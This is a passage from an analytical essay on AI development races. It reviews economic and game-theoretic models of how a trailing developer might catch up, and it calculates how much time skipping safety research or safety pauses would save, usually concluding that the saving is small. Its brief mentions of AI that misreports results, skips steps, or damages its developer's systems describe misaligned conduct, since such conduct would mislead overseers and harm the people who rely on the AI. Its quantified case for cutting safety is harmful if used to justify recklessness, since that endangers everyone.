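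Giving up some average progress for a chance to catch up can be a laggard's best way to win, even though the lead then tends to widen. Suppose the better of two research paths succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. If, for illustration, the leader chooses the better path 60 percent of the time and the laggard 40 percent, the gap narrows in 12.5 percent of periods and widens in 13.5 percent. If both always took the better path, they would succeed or fail together, so the gap would never change and the laggard could never catch up.

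Cabral's result holds only when the paths are almost equally good. If one is much better, both developers take it. In AI, if training ever larger models were far more productive than anything else, the trailing developer would have to train them too, with less compute, and would probably stay behind.

*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) gives another reason for a follower to abandon the conventional method. In its model, a follower that is further behind needs more effort to succeed with that method, because it has more knowledge and skill to acquire. A "crazy" method is less likely to succeed for the same effort, but the effort it takes doesn't depend on the gap. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method, and any further widening of the gap no longer discourages it.

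Andrews's example also comes from superconductor research. In the 1980s most researchers expected organic compounds to superconduct at the highest temperatures. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, weren't experts in those compounds and tried materials called perovskites instead. One of these became superconducting at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. The case shows that an unpopular approach can overtake a popular one, but people remember it because it worked, so it doesn't indicate how often such bets succeed.

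The two models differ most in how far a success moves the laggard. In Cabral's model it moves up one step, so a laggard several steps behind needs a run of successes to catch up. Andrews assumes that a single success puts the follower ahead, however large the gap. For an AI developer that is far behind, an unusual approach is useful mainly if it could produce such a jump.

### Can the leader match the bet?

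A leader with more compute can pursue the laggard's approach alongside its own. If it has ten times the laggard's compute, it can match the laggard's whole effort with a tenth of its own compute, which slows its main research by 5 percent at a research elasticity of 0.5. If it has only twice the laggard's compute, it must use half, which slows its main research by 29 percent. Matching five laggards that each have a tenth of its compute also takes half and slows its main research by the same amount.

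Copying the laggard's risky bet protects the leader best when success depends on the idea itself. Suppose an approach has a 10 percent chance of working for each developer. If it works for both at the same time or for neither, the laggard gains nothing on the leader. If success depends on each team's skill and luck, so that the two attempts are independent, the laggard still succeeds alone 9 percent of the time.

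The leader also has to know what the laggard is trying. Cabral compares the two-player race to a race between two sailboats, where the leading boat copies the other's course so that both get the same wind. With more boats, the best strategy becomes much more complicated. Cabral also conjectures that each competitor benefits from seeing the other's choice first. In AI, that advantage could go to the laggard, because it can learn something of the leader's methods from released models, while its own untested idea may be known only inside the company.

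A leader that can't identify the laggard's bet can still make risky bets of its own. With ten times the laggard's compute, it could spend half on five different long shots, each as large as the laggard's entire programme. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the leader would have a 41 percent chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower if the projects shared the same assumptions and tended to fail together, as projects within a large company may.

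The leader uses fewer resources if it waits, lets the laggard bear the failures, and copies whatever succeeds. How well this works depends on how quickly the leader can copy, as Gan's takeoff model can illustrate. Suppose the laggard starts its takeoff three months after the leader and, on the first day of that takeoff, discovers a method that makes its research compute several times as effective. The table gives the smallest gain in effectiveness that would let the laggard finish first.

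| Laggard's compute | Leader never copies | Leader copies after six months | Leader copies after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 2.5 times | 8.5 times | 27 times |
| A tenth of the leader's | 12 times | 89 times | 380 times |

The gains in the table are so large because the leader has more compute to use the method with. Once it copies the method, it is again the faster developer, so the laggard has to get far enough ahead before then. The calculation assumes that the leader can adopt the whole method at once. In practice, it might have to retrain its models or redesign its software, which would give the laggard more time. On the other hand, the laggard is unlikely to make its discovery on the first day.

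A trailing developer with half the leader's compute could plausibly win if it kept a new method secret for the whole takeoff. If the leader copied the method after three months, the trailing developer would need an extraordinary breakthrough or a way to eliminate its resource deficit. If it matched the leader's compute from the start of its own takeoff, it would need only a 3.4-fold gain, even with the method copied after three months.

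## Cutting safety to gain speed when a disaster would hit everyone

A risky research bet can fail and leave a trailing developer further behind. Skipping safety work is a more dependable way to gain time, because a developer that cancels a month of testing saves that month whether or not its ideas work. But the leader can skip the same work, and a disaster could destroy everything the developers were competing for.

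### How careful the leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains as how fast the team's talent, money and other resources would let it go if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so skipping precautions raises the score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

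Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the laggard is behind by a gap D. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard must choose a level just below s − D to overtake it. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − D to the laggard, since that is its chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

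s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader can keep the laggard from overtaking by setting its own safety at D/e. Lower safety would add danger for no benefit. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the race ends in disaster 70 percent of the time. Either doubling the gap to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers that to 40 percent. Doing both raises the gap divided by the enmity (D/e) to 1.2, and the leader takes every precaution.

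The laggard never wins in these cases. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to its score, so it could overtake a fully careful leader if it trailed by up to 1. But the leader gives up just enough of its own safety to stay ahead, so in this model cutting corners only makes the leader's victory more dangerous.

The more capabilities vary between teams, the less a trailing team can catch up by cutting corners. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Skipping all precautions is worth 1 whatever μ is, so it could make up a deficit as large as the whole range if μ is 1, but only a tenth of the range if μ is 10. Two teams are μ/3 apart on average, so a larger μ also makes the trailing team less likely to be close enough to threaten the leader. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 67 percent when μ is 1, 23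 percent when it is 4 and 10 percent when it is 10. Where AI falls on this scale depends on how many months a developer would save by skipping safety work, compared with how many it would save by using extra compute.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. When μ is 4 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 23 to 45 percent.

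### When luck also matters

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, so the most capable team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so that a higher score only improves the odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. When m is 10, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73 percent of the time. The table shows solutions of their equations for m = 10 alongside the results without luck.

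| Gap | Enmity | Disaster, without luck | Disaster, with luck | Laggard wins, with luck | Laggard wins, with luck, if both take every precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 70% | 71% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 40% | 51% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0.2% |

Once luck affects who wins, cutting safety helps the laggard a lot, even though the leader may respond by cutting safety too. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, so the laggard, which wins less often, gives up less by cutting them. With a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader keeps its safety at 0.57 while the laggard cuts its own to 0.12, which narrows the difference in their scores from 0.6 to 0.15. The laggard still loses most of the time, and when it wins, it causes a disaster 88 percent of the time.

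If luck matters even more, cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage, so both teams become more careful. With an m of 5, a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the trailing team wins 38 percent of the time and the probability of disaster falls to 55 percent.

In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster, which leaves out some of the danger. In an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's tests can cause one too. Each state then controls less of the total danger, so it has less reason to take precautions, and the race becomes riskier.

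### What developers know about each other

A leader cuts its precautions when it knows a rival is close, so knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, a μ of 4 and an enmity of 1, the formulas by Armstrong and colleagues give a 23 percent probability of disaster if everyone knows everyone's capability. The probability falls to 8 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if no team knows even its own. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck matters enough, a race is safer if capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own, because a state that knows it is far behind tends to compete less.

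A developer that wrongly believes it is behind may take the risks a trailing developer would. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example mostly concerns how many missiles each side built, so it provides little evidence of how readily a developer that thinks it is behind would drop precautions.

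### Waiting until the technology is safer

Teams in these models choose their precautions once and can't wait to learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait, and each state's knowledge of the technology grows at random times. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy without danger. The full text is a preliminary draft, but the public abstract gives the same main findings.

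A simpler case helps explain who gambles. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits but has one chance to deploy early. It wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the leader wins safely. If it values the outcomes as in Armstrong's model, deploying early pays when

e × w > (1 − e) × d.

If the chance of disaster is 10 percent and enmity is 0.5, the laggard needs more than a 10 percent chance of winning for cutting safety to be worthwhile. If enmity is 0.9, it needs only a little over 1.1 percent.

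A developer far behind the leader gives up because its early version would almost never win, so deploying it would risk a disaster for almost no benefit.

A rival that is level with the leader has more to lose by gambling, because it can win half the time by waiting. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it level. With the same 10 percent chance of disaster, gambling is worthwhile only if its chance of winning exceeds 30 percent when enmity is 0.5, or 12 percent when enmity is 0.9. In the full model, a level rival can also compromise by deploying the weaker version, which is as powerful as the laggard's best version but safer.

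The danger comes from a trailing developer that is too far behind to expect to win safely but close enough that an early version of its AI would work. If its enmity toward the leader is high, it cuts safety. The leader may then deploy a riskier version too, partly to finish before the trailing developer causes a disaster.

A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, whereas in Armstrong's model a smaller gap never makes the race safer. Armstrong's laggard is less capable, but its AI is no more dangerous than the leader's at a given safety level. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard also knows less about the technology, so its AI is more dangerous than the leader's at the same level of performance. This assumption seems realistic for AI if safety depends on research that the laggard hasn't done, and less so if the leader publishes that research. Stafford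 and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard catch up, since reducing enmity may work better.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

People sometimes use a technology more recklessly when it becomes safer, which is called *risk compensation*. In a race, this can outweigh the benefit of safety research.

In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Suppose each attempt to deploy the most powerful available version has a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both states hold back, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. The model's equations imply that the race ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time. If safety research cuts the 22 percent chance to 15 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version at once, and the race ends in disaster about 16 percent of the time.

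The first figure assumes that the states settle on the safest behaviour that neither would want to abandon. If they didn't, the race would already be more dangerous, and the research would do less harm or might even help. Having only a few versions to choose from also makes the jump larger. If the states could adjust their precautions gradually, the change would probably be smoother.

Once states deploy their most powerful version at every stage of the race, making it safer only reduces the danger. States with high enmity reach that point sooner, so safety research is less likely to backfire among them. A similar argument applies to AI developers that would release their strongest model anyway.

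### When only the careless developer pays

Some accidents mainly hurt the developer that caused them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers that skip precautions work v times as fast but lose everything they have earned with probability p.

Suppose the race is short and the final prize far outweighs any income along the way. Two careful developers each expect half the prize. Two careless developers also expect to split it and finish v times as fast, but each has a probability p of losing its half. The expected payoff per unit of time is therefore (1 − p)v times as high when both are careless as when both are careful. If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast and p is above one third, both are better off when both are careful.

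But a careless developer that races a careful one can take the whole prize. In the model, developers tend to copy whoever earns more, and carelessness spreads unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78 percent in this example. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, developers end up cutting corners even though they would all be better off if nobody did. With five developers, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer that beats the rest.

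The developers in this model have equal resources. A laggard that became 1.5 times as fast by skipping precautions could overtake a careful leader only if its normal speed was more than two-thirds of the leader's, assuming they started together.

The risk of a loss that it alone would bear does little to deter a trailing developer that expects to lose the race. If second place earns nothing, a developer certain to come second has nothing to lose by gambling, however likely an accident is. The risk of a shared disaster gives it a reason to hold back, because it would also lose whatever it stood to gain from the leader winning safely.

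Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster hits the careful developer too, and found little difference in short races. But the careful developer can then lose only what it earned in the race, which is very little if a careless rival has beaten it. It would lose far more in a disaster that killed people or ended its other business, so the finding doesn't apply to the disasters that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

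Careful developers do better when the race is long and income along the way matters more than the final prize. Developers are more likely to cut safety if they expect a short takeoff in which one of them wins nearly everything.

### Would a developer that fears disaster take the risk?

A trailing developer has a selfish reason to be careful if it believes that cutting safety could destroy it along with everyone else. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for the developer that does it.

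Armstrong's model can allow for this fear because enmity depends on both how much a developer dislikes its rival and how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a laggard values its own safe victory at 100, the leader's at 0 and a disaster at −900. Its own victory is 100 better than the leader's and 1,000 better than a disaster, so its enmity is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The leader can then take every precaution with a lead of only 0.1 over this laggard.

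*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about states that can either race or pause. In its model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while pausing is safe. According to the equations, a laggard that would win 5 percent of the time if both states paused can raise its chance of winning to 18 percent by racing while the leader pauses. If losing safely is worth nothing to the laggard, it will race unless it considers a catastrophe at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A government that took human extinction seriously would probably put the figure much higher, and would pause.

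This works only if the laggard agrees that the danger is real. In the earlier example of Armstrong's race without luck, with a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution. But suppose the laggard thinks skipping precautions is only half as dangerous as the leader believes. It could overtake a fully careful leader by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4. The leader would expect that to end in disaster 60 percent of the time, but the laggard would expect only 30 percent. The laggard would therefore value winning this way at 0.7, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win.

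To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.6, where the laggard can't pass it even by dropping every precaution. At that level, the leader expects a disaster 40 percent of the time. Its own view of the danger hasn't changed, but the laggard's beliefs determine how careful it can be without losing the lead.

Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief to later work. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to addressing them by letting states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds disaster less cuts safety more, and a more careful rival then cuts some too.

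AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more, and the rest put it lower. The people who run trailing developers may have different views from researchers in general, but they are unlikely to all agree with one another.

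When several developers trail the leader, the one least worried about a disaster matters most. If each of five has an independent 20 percent chance of dismissing the danger, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one does. For its view to matter, that developer must also be close enough to threaten the leader.

Developers that agree about the danger might still race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster that would hurt everyone equally doesn't affect the decision to deploy first, because a developer that waits is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival. On this view, developers wouldn't be discouraged from racing even if the potential disaster were worse.

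Tan's argument is most convincing when the rivals are equally reckless, because the danger is then about the same whoever deploys first. It is weaker when the leader is careful, because the laggard must take fewer precautions than the leader to overtake, which adds to the danger. The worse the disaster would be, the more reason the laggard has to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that one side's decision to race affects how likely the other is to race. A developer that treats its rival's recklessness as fixed may therefore contribute to it.

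However, a trailing developer may not know how careful the leader is. If it assumes the leader is also cutting safety, it will think overtaking adds less danger. It may also accept a danger it fully recognises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

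## How many months skipped safety work buys against a compute deficit

The race models in the previous section put safety on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it hard to compare a cut in safety with a shortage of chips. Gan's takeoff model allows that comparison because it treats safety research as one of three uses of compute. The baseline shares are 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research. Gan gives no results for a developer with less total compute than its rival, so the figures below for a trailing developer are new calculations from Gan's equations.

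### From compute to months

Gan measures capability, F, on an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The index grows at the rate

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and ε is the research elasticity. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with an AI of capability F, which rises tenfold over the takeoff. With ε at 0.5, a developer needs four times the research compute to do research twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months, so research speed would double every year even if the AI stopped improving.

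Getting from 0 to 1 takes a fixed amount of accumulated research, and a developer with less compute takes longer to accumulate it. If the leader needs 18 months, a laggard with a fraction k of the leader's research compute needs T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / √k

The 1.5 is the leader's 18 months expressed in years. For a laggard with half the research compute, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.83 × 1.41, or 3.59. Its base-2 logarithm is 1.84, and multiplying by 12 converts this to 22.1 months.

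These inputs describe a scenario. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, as do the number of companies and the danger levels that Gan uses elsewhere in the model. Gan assumed the elasticity, compute growth, the tenfold rise in productivity and the division of compute.

### What a laggard gains from each cut

The table shows how many months a laggard needs if it starts on the same day as the leader. The leader keeps to the baseline shares and finishes in 18 months.

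| Laggard's compute | Same shares as the leader | Safety share moved to research | Customer share moved to research | Both moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 22.1 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| A fifth | 28.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| A tenth | 33.1 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 28.2 |

A trailing developer with half the leader's compute saves 0.6 months, or about 18 days, by dropping all safety research. It saves 3.8 months by turning away every customer. Safety research gets so little compute in the baseline that moving all of it to capabilities research increases the compute for that research by only a tenth, which makes it about 5 percent faster.

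A laggard that starts on the same day as the leader has to match the leader's research compute to finish level with it. It can do that by dropping safety research only if it has at least 91 percent of the leader's total compute. If it stops serving customers instead, 53 percent is enough, and if it does both, 50 percent is enough. These thresholds don't depend on the elasticity.

Skipping safety research matters more between developers with similar resources. With equal compute, a developer that skips it can reach the first milestone 1.4 months after its rival and still finish the takeoff at the same time. A developer that stops serving customers can make up seven months. The leading American developers are usually a few months apart, so skipping safety research could decide a race between two of them if their compute were nearly equal and the gap unusually small.

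In Gan's model, a developer that finishes second can still win the main commercial prize, though each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Against the leader alone, the laggard with half the compute wins 42 percent of the time. Dropping safety research raises that to 43 percent, and dropping customers raises it to 49 percent. Gan chose 1.08 so that developers in the model would put half their compute into research, so it isn't measured from any real market.

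A short delay can mean a large gap in capability. When the leader finishes, the laggard with half the compute is four months from finishing but has reached only 0.44 on the index. If it had dropped safety research, it would be at 0.48. If it had turned away its customers instead, it would be at 0.91 and would finish nine days after the leader. Those nine days could still matter if the first developer to finish can quickly shut out its rivals.

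Dropping safety research saves little time when it takes 5 percent of compute, but it would save more if developers normally spent more on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. If both developers spent 20 percent of their compute on safety and 30 percent on customers, dropping the safety research would save a laggard with half the leader's compute two months, or half of its deficit.

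### Giving up revenue

Turning away customers may save less time than the table suggests. At most 27 percent of one frontier developer's compute spending went to serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, which Gan cites in the same paper. If customers get 27 percent and safety gets 5 percent, research already gets the other 68 percent. A laggard with half the leader's compute would then finish in 20.1 months by dropping its customers, or in 19.8 months by dropping safety research too. To draw level with the leader by doing both, it would need at least 68 percent of the leader's compute.

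A developer without customers may also struggle to pay for new chips. In the baseline calculation, its compute keeps doubling every six months after it turns customers away. If the doubling time lengthened to nine months, the laggard with half the compute would finish in 21.1 months instead of 18.3. With a twelve-month doubling time, it would take 22.9 months, longer than if it had kept its customers. Turning customers away stops saving time once the doubling time reaches about ten and a half months, so the developer would need investors or a government to replace most of the lost income.

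The laggard can reduce that cost by keeping its customers until late in the takeoff. If it turns them away at month 15, it finishes in 20.4 months, saving 1.7 months and losing about five and a half months of revenue. Turning them away from the start saves 3.8 months but loses all its revenue for more than 18 months.

The chips that served customers also have to be suitable for research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a securities filing, according to Gan, but the filing also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. The leader can turn away customers too. If both developers put all their compute into research, the leader finishes in 14.4 months and the laggard in 18, so the laggard is again almost four months behind.

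### Skipping the waits

A careful developer may also stop capability research for a while to test a model or let safety research catch up. A laggard that doesn't stop gains whatever time the leader loses this way, without extra compute.

A leader that pauses often loses less time than the pause lasts, because its compute keeps growing. In Gan's equations, a three-month pause delays the leader's finish by 1.1 months at the start of the takeoff, 1.8 months at month 9, and the full three months just before the end. The leader would have to pause for almost ten months at the start, or about four months at the end, for the laggard with half the compute to catch up. A laggard can therefore gain far more time by skipping a late pause than the 18 days it saves by dropping baseline safety research.

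Only pauses that delay research count toward the months gained by skipping safety work. If a developer already uses a new model for its own research while testing it for release, a longer test delays sales but not the takeoff.

### How much research speed depends on compute

A compute deficit slows the trailing developer more when the elasticity is higher. The table repeats the calculation for elasticities from 0.25 to 1, keeping the leader's takeoff at 18 months.

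| Elasticity | Half the compute, same shares | Half, safety share moved | Half, customer share moved | A fifth, same shares | A fifth, everything on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 28.2 | 23.5 |
| 0.75 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 30.1 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 31.0 | 25.3 |

A laggard with half the leader's compute has what the leader had six months earlier, so if both start on the same day, it falls less than six months behind, even at an elasticity of 1. In one of Gan's alternatives, compute doubles only every 20 months. The laggard then takes 24.1 months at an elasticity of 0.5, and dropping safety research shortens that by 0.9 months.

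The length of the takeoff is also uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts have medians from 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the leader took 9 months, a laggard with half the compute would finish 2.7 months later. If the leader took 36 months, the laggard would finish 5.4 months later. With a 5 percent safety share, dropping safety research would save the laggard between 0.4 and 0.7 months.

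Gan assumed an elasticity of 0.5, but there is some independent support for a figure near it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes human and AI researchers, and compute means the chips that run their experiments. If two developers have equal labour, the elasticity is 0.45, and the laggard with half the compute needs 21.9 months.

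However, AIs that do research need chips too. Once they do most of the work, a developer with half the chips has roughly half the labour as well as half the experiments, so by this formula it works at half the speed, which is an elasticity of 1. The true elasticity might be lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, an effect that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes in its model. But elasticity could well rise during a takeoff, which would hurt the trailing developer.

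### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The arrival formula doesn't include φ, the productivity that better AI gives to research, so as long as the leader takes 18 months, the laggard with half the compute takes 22.1, however much AI speeds up research. But φ does affect the gap in capability when the leader finishes. The laggard is then at 0.71 on the index if AI doesn't speed up research at all, 0.44 with Gan's tenfold speed-up, and 0.26 with a hundredfold speed-up. Evidence of acceleration therefore helps show how large a capability gap a lead of a few months creates.

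The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

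Other ways of analysing the same data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

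The estimate was partly based on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders who compare only public models might therefore miss an acceleration inside the leading company.

AI's share of the acceleration is less certain. METR tentatively guesses about 80 percent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips account for part of the extra progress. Both could be right about compute, because METR's claim is about training finished models and Tadepalli's is about running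 experiments.

If Tadepalli is right, a laggard gets a smaller speedup from the same AI. Suppose AI doubles the research labour at two developers, but only the leader has enough compute to double its experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, the leader's progress becomes twice as fast, while the laggard's becomes 1.46 times as fast.

Another explanation is more encouraging for a trailing developer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page that dates from 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responds to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025, so it may have gained the same benefit later. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before its speed-up, and by this account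 it then overtook OpenAI using a method that OpenAI had used first.

OpenAI's own data on pretraining loss show an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models on text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

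This may have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. On this view, OpenAI also had spare compute it could quickly use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, which fits that explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

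Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published the company's loss curve, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2 was a far more capable product than GPT-4 despite its similar loss, so a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that AI became useful seven times as fast.

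None of this tests the tenfold speed-up that Gan assumes for a takeoff. METR's doubling is fairly good evidence that progress at one leading company has accelerated, and weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes in its subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In a takeoff that short, the laggard would be fewer months behind, but each month would cover more progress.

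### Whether a shortage of chips slows the laggard

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be some of the most useful evidence on how badly a trailing developer needs more chips. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that rivals could move faster if they knew what it knows.

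How much a compute deficit would hurt a laggard depends on what limits research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour, data, compute for experiments and compute for training. If AI can't take over some research tasks, extra chips help the leader less because people still have to do those tasks, so a laggard with equally good staff would lose less from its compute deficit. If experiments are the bottleneck, the leader can use its extra chips to run more of them, and the laggard falls further behind.

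Developers might find ways around a shortage of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several, including learning more from small experiments, using less compute per experiment and finding improvements that need no experiments. A trailing developer has the most reason to look for these methods. They would be more valuable to it than to the leader, unless the leader could copy them and run more experiments too.

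The same paper explains why some discoveries favour developers with more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they train with little. A trailing developer that copies such an improvement may therefore gain less from it than the leader does.

Researchers have estimated the returns to research effort, which help determine whether better software could keep speeding up software research without more chips. But compute grew quickly during the years these estimates cover, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on that growth. If so, the estimates are too high, and a laggard would find it harder to compensate for having fewer chips with better software than they imply.

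### When safety work adds speed

The calculations so far assume that safety research doesn't make AI more capable, but in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. If each chip used for safety research advanced capability half as much as a chip used for capability research, dropping safety research would save the laggard with half the leader's compute 0.3 months instead of 0.6.

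A trailing developer could even lose time by dropping safety research if that made its AI a worse researcher. Moving the 5 percent safety share to capabilities research makes that research 4.9 percent faster, so a 4.7 percent fall in research productivity would cancel the gain. AI that misreported its results or quietly skipped difficult steps could easily waste that much of other researchers' time, although nobody seems to have measured this for a developer that cut its safety research.

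Safety and capabilities work also overlap in training. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to write code, solve science problems, and be honest and harmless. A developer can't skip that stage and still have a useful research assistant, though it could leave out the parts that concern only safety.

An accident could delay the trailing developer by more than the time saved by skipping safety research. Suppose a model damages the developer's own systems near the end of the takeoff and stops research for a month. The developer then finishes almost a month later than it would have without the accident, but dropping safety research saved it only about 18 days.

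A laggard would still have reason to cut some safety work. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, probably does little to make it a better AI researcher. A laggard that cares only about speed could keep the safety work that makes its AI more reliable and drop the rest. It would then save less than 0.6 months of research time, plus whatever time it gained by not pausing when the leader does.

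## Evidence from drug development

Drug development is a real example of these races, and outsiders can observe each stage. A drug candidate goes through laboratory and animal tests and then three phases of human trials, which makes the process a longer version of the two-stage patent race. Phase I usually tests safety in fewer than 30 people, Phase II tests safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred, and Phase III may enrol thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs at large companies of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in 2000 dollars.

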